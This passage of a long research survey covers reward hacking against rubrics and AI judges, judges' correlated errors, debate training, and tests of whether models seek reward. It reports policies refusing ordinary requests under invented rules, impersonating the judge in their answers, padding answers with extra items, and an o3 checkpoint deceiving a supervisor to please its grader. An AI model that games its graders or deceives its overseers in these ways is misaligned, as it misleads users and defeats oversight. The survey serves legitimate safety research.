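| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three symptoms, and the answer gives two |
| Reading in something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a reason, and the answer gives only the advice |
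| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading by rubric rather than one model's blind spots. That conclusion may be too broad, since both training judges are OpenAI models. The count would also miss any errors that the whole panel shares with the training judges.

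### A measure without a second judge

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. Then they compute the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in its instructions.

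self-internalization gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with the rubric

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without seeing the rubric as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it didn't help show when to stop training. The measure works because even the starting model satisfies the rubric fairly well when shown it. In medicine, the panel gave the starting model 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without.

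The measure can't detect faults in the rubric, because the rubric is the target. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until late in training, even though the policy's answers were getting worse in ways the rubric barely covered.

### Exploiting the rubric instead of the judge

Suppose a rubric for the rent control question gives a point for each relevant argument an answer names. A policy could exploit a careless judge by hinting at arguments without stating them, and a more careful judge would withhold those points. The policy could also exploit the rubric by listing fifteen arguments, several based on false claims. Even a careful judge would have to award most of these points because the rubric deducts nothing for falsehoods or padding.

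Testing the grader and testing the rubric require different comparisons. To test the grader, researchers can have two judges apply the same rubric to the same answers, because a difference in scores then comes from how the judges apply it. To test the rubric, they can have the same judges assess the same answers with and without it, because a difference then comes from what the rubric asks for.

Mahmoud and colleagues made the second comparison on 500 prompts from the strong-judge medical run. When the panel judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7.

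| Quality, rated without the rubric | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. The rubrics help explain why, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share it met of the criteria about errors and unwanted content slipped from 52% to 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this link as a correlation because they didn't retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric.

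The judges still had a written standard when they worked without the rubric. They were instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness, to count false claims, and to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers fit the description of the lower-scoring answer rather well, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. The comparison establishes a conflict between two standards, the rubric and these instructions. The instructions seem closer to what a patient would want, but no patients or doctors took part.

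On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and its answers grew less, to about 1.7 times their original length.

The overall rating still fell after training with the strong judge, but by less than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Ratings made without the rubric therefore reflect both careless judging during training and an incomplete rubric. To separate these effects, researchers also need a second judge that applies the original rubric.

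Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical and scientific answers, so their results bear on values only by analogy. The closest analogy is their result on safety disclaimers. The policy learned to add them, and it met 60% of the criteria asking for them, up from 26%, but judges who rated its answers without the rubric scored them slightly lower on safety.

A rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include is likely to cause similar trouble for honesty, which depends heavily on what an answer leaves out. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes tests in which the available evidence can't settle the question, so an honest answer has to say so. In one example, an answer that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest answer under an AI-written rubric.

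### When the gold score turns downward

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge in both their medical run and a second run on science questions. In the medical run, the gold score declined after about step 240 while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score declined more steeply in the science run, falling 21.5 points from its peak near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. As in Mahmoud's experiments, the subject matter limits what these runs can show about values.

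Yang and colleagues treat only divergence between the curves as a sign of exploitation, not the size of the gap, because a fixed bias in Claude would shift its curve without changing its shape. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change with the policy could still change the curve's shape.

In the individual verdicts at step 600, the training judge passed 41.5% of medical criteria that Claude failed, while the reverse happened with only 2.5%. However, the same imbalance would appear if Claude, the gold judge, were too strict. The answers themselves are more convincing evidence, because a reader can see that they are poor without relying on Claude's scores. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

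*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar divergence with training judges of 1.7 billion parameters. All the policies eventually received very high proxy scores, but their gold scores fell. The fall was steepest when the training judge gave its verdict without reasoning first.

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, Rubric Dropout, tries to keep a policy from relying on any single criterion. At each training step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, and the reward counts only the ones that remain. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores stay comparable. A tidy template that satisfies "well-organized" earns nothing for it on steps when that criterion is missing. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, removing about half the criteria gave these gold scores on the full rubric:

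| | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric in training | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric in training | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the later decline but did not stop it. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The 2-point gain in medicine could be chance, because nearly every setting had only one training run and results vary between runs. Two runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and 23.1% in medicine, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

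Redundant criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight, so the policy can usually still earn credit for the same habit. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a block, which raised the late gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with dropping criteria individually.

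Dropout varies the criteria from step to step, but the same judge still applies them, so it does little to correct a judge that is lenient on every criterion. It also can't add a penalty that is missing from the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary method that repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts.

### Gains that survive a change of judge

Some policies do well in these comparisons. For *QUBRIC* (2026), researchers trained the same starting model with three different judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the three resulting policies similar ratings, all well above the starting model's, although one of the training judges was also a Sonnet model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that four AI judges each preferred the trained model in 57% to 62% of comparisons and the starting model in fewer than 17%. A small group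 of non-expert human raters also tended to prefer the trained model.

In one case the gain was larger with a judge from another family. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.069 when scored by the original judges and 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8, on the same 12 tasks. The researchers optimized the agent's instructions, not its weights, which probably gave the agent less opportunity to adapt to the judges' quirks.

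Agreement like this may mean that the improvement is real, or that the policy has learned to fool the held-out judge as well. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know the training judge's errors in advance.

### Biases planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in CHERRL, their setup with a planted bonus, which also lets them estimate when exploitation starts. They looked for the first step at which two measures had passed their thresholds: the average gap between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

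| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | Medical answers | 68 | 68–79 |
| "Feel free to ask" and similar phrases | Medical answers | 91 | 91–95 |
| A favored group of words | Following instructions | 116 | 115–161 |
| Three-part structure | Following instructions | 301 | 301–443 |
| Praise for its own answer | Medical answers | 460 | 460–466 |
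| Praise for its own answer | Following instructions | 478 | 478–492 |

Policies tended to discover a bias sooner when the feature already appeared in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In the runs on following instructions, the ratio was 1.09 for the favored words and 0.53 for self-praise, which the policy took about four times as long to exploit. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that the features a policy exploits first may be hard to distinguish from good work.

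Researchers can also use the known onsets to test methods for detecting exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs, including the proxy scores, but not the clean scores or any information about the planted bias. By comparing answers from different stages of training, the agent detected exploitation in all six runs and placed its onset within 20 steps of the known onset on average. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled checkpoint separately missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

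CHERRL's clean score is not strictly held out, because it is part of the reward and comes from the same Qwen model that decides whether to award the bonus. A policy could therefore exploit the clean judge's own biases without creating a gap between the two scores, so the design reveals only the error that the researchers planted.

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished policies on independent benchmarks, not all of which showed the damage. The policy that learned to praise itself while following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers to general requests, the self-praising policy scored higher than the one trained without the bonus, 10.5 to 8.5. They suspect that some of the habits their policies learned also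 earn higher scores from Arena-Hard's judge.

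## When the held-out grader agrees for the wrong reason

A model can pass a held-out test because the new judge shares the training judge's weakness, as may have happened with the self-praising policy on Arena-Hard. It can also pass by giving graders whatever it believes they reward. Adding another AI judge does little to fix either problem, so researchers have turned to questions with known answers and to experiments on what models believe about their graders.

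### Bad answers that the gold judge rewards

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a false pass. Researchers at Meta and Yale adapted Gao's design, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used about 164,000 of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three small policies on these judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

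Judges that didn't reason led to the usual overoptimization at every size up to 14 billion parameters, and larger judges only delayed it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at the proxy and gold scores would conclude that training had worked.

The researchers read over 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added a favorable assessment of its own answer in a form that a judge could mistake for part of the grading material. Such an answer would give a user no help and a false explanation, but the gold judge scored these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

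The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks to score 86.2% on hard prompts and 90.8% in creative writing. The policies built on the other two base models did not match these results. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so the scores don't show how well the strategy would work on other developers' judges.

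How closely a training judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict which policies would mislead it. In the agreement scores below, 100 means identical scoring and about 0 means chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
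| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point, yet the effect disappeared without the imitation step. Policies also exploited an 8-billion-parameter judge more severely when it had learned from the gold judge's shortest reasoning, about 43 tokens per verdict, than from reasoning of about 200 tokens.

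One plausible explanation is that the training judge picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so a policy that found ways to exploit the training judge could exploit the gold judge too. The study doesn't test this directly, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the training judges had learned nothing from GPT-4.1. Still, a held-out grader can influence a policy indirectly. No policy trained on the gold judge's scores, but the training judge had learned from those scores and the reasoning behind them.

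### Why judges make the same mistakes

Judges that never learned from one another can still share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

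Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced any link between the models. A developer who assumes a judge is unrelated because it comes from a different company could easily end up with such a pair.

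Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they instead agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more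 similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others and showed that shared mistakes distort judging. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to the questions it gets wrong, so it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked written answers from a range of models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, including models from other families, even when the analysis held accuracy constant.

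These studies used older models and questions with definite answers, so they don't measure how often judges share mistakes about fairness or honesty. They still complicate the usual advice to pick a stronger held-out judge, because a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes but may share a larger fraction of them with other strong models.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel of judges looks safer because several would have to be wrong at once. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and a majority is wrong on 10.4%.

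Now suppose that on 40% of answers the three judges always reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and that they err independently on the rest. Each judge still misjudges 20% of answers, but the correlation between any two judges' errors is now 0.4. The panel's error rates become

all three wrong = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 8.5%

majority wrong = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.104 = 14.2%

Unanimous mistakes are now more than ten times as common, although no individual judge has become worse.

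A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into a number of independent judges. If k judges' errors each have variance v and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

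With r at 0.4, the three judges in the example are worth 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation r of 0.391 for nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the standard.

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at r = 0.391 |
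|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 |

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Using different model families barely helped. The correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

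Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the result was similar on a benchmark where judges pick the better of two answers and their choices are checked against a label. There, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. People's errors overlapped less, and Kohli estimates that ten human verdicts on the sentence tasks were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

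An average correlation can also understate how often every judge is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed the same 3% of questions on each of two tests (16 of 480 and 6 of 200), far more than their average correlation predicted. The gap remained with only one model per provider. These counts are small, and mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of the shared failures.

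This matters for trained policies because training can make a rare shared mistake common.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems with known answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them itself, and trained on pairs of answers to prefer the ones it had accepted. It had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the model accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward.

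| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| The model, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The table shows the mildest of three runs. On average, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Rewarding the policy only when the whole panel approved did not solve the problem either.

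Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than adding judges. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt told it to rework the problem and compare, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The judge could evidently solve most of the problems, but seeing a plausible answer first misled it.

This remedy depends on having an answer to match. A judge of even-handedness could write down each side's best arguments on rent control before reading the policy's answer. But the judge would still have to decide whether the policy's answer presented those arguments fairly, and a stock phrase might sway that decision.

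Zhou's model was also unusually error-prone by design. The judge's pass rate can't exceed the policy's accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so an accurate policy has less room to exploit its judge. When the model could reason first and got 84% of problems right, its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model was already right 89% of the time and its pass rate did not exceed its accuracy.

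### Checking against known answers

Known answers expose exploitation even when every judge accepts wrong answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on similar mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. The training judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but no combination improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average, and many reduced it. In one, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

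When the same training rewarded correct answers instead of the judges' approval, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers. Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families. Late in training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

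Many of the answers the judge accepted were almost right. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

A rise in the accuracy of sampled answers can overstate how much a policy has learned. On the training problems, the policies' randomly sampled answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of these and found that most of the improvement came from the policies more often producing the answers that were already their most probable. The accuracy of those most probable answers had barely changed.

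### Debate with the answers held back

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used known answers to study judge exploitation in a much more capable model and to test a possible remedy. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed training judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

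In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The policy trained in both roles, but after training only the solver's first answer matters.

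The baseline policy soon began to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising on new problems while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers less and less. The policy used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. These comments resemble the false assessments that misled gpt-oss-120b, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

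With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Using the judge alone instead of correct answers lowered peak accuracy by 4.7 points, and debate recovered 2.1 of them, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than that gain. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't know when to stop the baseline run.

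The comparison also shows that a test on new prompts can be misleading. A large gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones is a standard sign of overfitting. The most accurate policy, which was trained on correct answers, had a much larger gap than either policy trained with the judge, so a developer who relied on this sign alone would have worried about it most. Kenton and colleagues don't know why its gap was larger.

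In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even then, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and almost never conceded that a solution was right. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Letting the solver rebut the critic made the weakened judge more reliable, though the solver's rebuttals also became more aggressive.

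Debate could go differently on questions of value. The judge in this study only had to decide whether a final answer was correct, and the judge and policy came from the same model family. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. A critic could accuse the rent control answer of bias just as convincingly whether or not it was biased.

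Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggests using a stronger held-out judge as a substitute for the truth when a task has no known answer. That would bring back the weakness that the Llama policy exploited. The mathematics results are convincing because they were checked against an answer key, which the policy could not influence by being persuasive.

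### A model that expects a grader

A reward-seeking model could pass a held-out test even when every judge is accurate. For example, it may write a fair summary of the rent control debate only because it predicts graders will reward fairness, and the judges would be right to give that summary a high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking. In the paper, the grader can be a reward model in training, a judge in a test or a monitor after release. Replacing the judge doesn't expose reward-seeking, because it changes who scores the answer but not what the model expects a grader to want. Adding tests for honesty or fairness doesn't expose it either if the model can tell what they are testing.

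Højmark and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs instead of its judge. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, about what graders and other authorities prefer. They then fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader rewards a behavior and OpenAI's leadership opposes it, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model can't copy the behavior from them.

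The grader's and the user's preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that graders like a certain coding style might reasonably infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might doubt them or recognize a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

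The most relevant experiment for values makes a model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then it can complete a coding assignment only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

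| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader, sometimes after stating in its reasoning that this meant deceiving the supervisor. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, gave a similar result, with a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large difference for the late one.

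After either kind of fine-tuning, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before, probably because all the documents made honesty more prominent. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its original rate, so most of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. That copy kept its promise 91% of the time and would have scored high on an ordinary honesty test, but its record would be little evidence of how it would behave under a grader with other priorities.

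Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) against each other in every possible pairing, and tested four checkpoints from the same run. The grader's influence relative to the other three grew during training, on average over 14 sets of tasks. The outcomes of conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. A general increase in obedience to authority would not produce this pattern.

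To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They suspect that this version had learned its preference less thoroughly.

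They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Changing a model's beliefs about its grader detects different failures from changing the judge. The invented policy that writes "both sides have a point" may have no belief that a grader exists, and it might keep that habit whatever it learned about graders. An unrelated judge could expose the habit, but changing the policy's beliefs might not. For a reward-seeking model, a change in beliefs could reveal the problem even if an unrelated judge does not.

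The same method could test for even-handedness. Researchers would teach one copy of the model that graders reward taking a side while the developer wants balance, and teach another copy the reverse. A model with a settled disposition to be fair would write balanced answers in both cases, while a reward-seeking one would take a side when it believed graders rewarded that.

The o3 results come from a single training run of an older model, mostly on short coding tasks, but newer systems show signs of similar tendencies. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Awareness alone doesn't show that the model would put satisfying the grader above following its developer's wishes.

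Fine-tuning on the documents also creates a new model, which may differ from the original in more than the intended beliefs. A negative result is especially hard to interpret, because two copies that behave alike may be indifferent to their grader or may not have recalled the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably, and they aren't sure that it will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

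## Fresh human raters as the held-out grader

When policies can mislead AI judges from several developers, the obvious alternative is human graders. People don't share a pretraining run with the policy, and most training is ultimately meant to satisfy people. But paid raters follow instructions, work under time pressure and take shortcuts, and a policy can learn to satisfy raters who work this way without acquiring the intended value.

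### Testing a model on the people who trained it

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave an early warning about testing a policy with the same pool of raters used to train it. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a chosen style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Workers from the data-labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned from these choices. Scale's workers also judged the finished policies. The researchers called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A good result shows that the reward model and the policy fit the workers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about. Training also gives the policy an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

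The summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening text. Workers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Workers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and some may have checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The same workers would reward copying in any later test.

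The workers' preferences also differed from the researchers'. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the workers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a passage and 46% on Reddit summaries. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time. After the same correction for chance that Goel and colleagues used, agreement is 0.47 among the researchers, but between researchers and workers it is only 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries. A policy could therefore fit the workers' preferences closely and still be far from what the researchers wanted.

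### Labelers who produced no training data

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT had overfitted to its labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing (19.6 of 22.4 points) when predicting the preferences of new labelers.

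This result concerns the reward models, not the policy. Most of the comparisons involved answers from models that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that are equally accurate on ordinary answers can give very different scores to answers selected using one of them.

Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate set of labelers, who produced no training data, to compare the models' outputs. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers, who in the main comparison chose the largest InstructGPT model over a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The paper concludes that InstructGPT is not simply overfitted to its training labelers' preferences. The result gives that conclusion some support, because if the model had learned tastes peculiar to the original 40 or so contractors, the new labelers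 would have preferred it less often.

New labelers are only a partial hold-out if the same researchers recruit and instruct them in the same way. The new labelers came from the same vendors as the old ones, but they skipped a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers, which made them somewhat more independent. The researchers still wrote the labeling instructions, though, and a policy can overfit to instructions as well as to people.

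When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. New labelers given the same instruction could easily reward the same hedging.

The final evaluation changed one instruction. Labelers put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation. InstructGPT's success under the second standard is better evidence against overfitting than success under the first would have been, although the same team wrote both standards.

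### People rate ever more optimized summaries

Even raters from the original pool can reveal some overfitting, because the policy is trained on a reward model's predictions of their choices, and those predictions may be wrong. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used an early version of their reward model to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, and varied the strength of the KL penalty so that the policies ranged from lightly to heavily optimized. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

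Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with an artificial gold standard instead of human raters. Differences in taste between two groups of raters can't explain the fall, because the reward model had learned from the same team of labelers.

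Stiennon and colleagues also measured the reward model's bias toward longer summaries. They had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy could exploit that difference by writing longer summaries, and human raters could detect this.

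But people also rewarded length to some extent. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, raters preferred them to the human-written reference summaries about 5 percentage points less often. The larger policy still won about 65% of the time. The raters' votes don't show whether the lost points reflect a bias or a reasonable preference for more detail, because that depends on what a summary is for.

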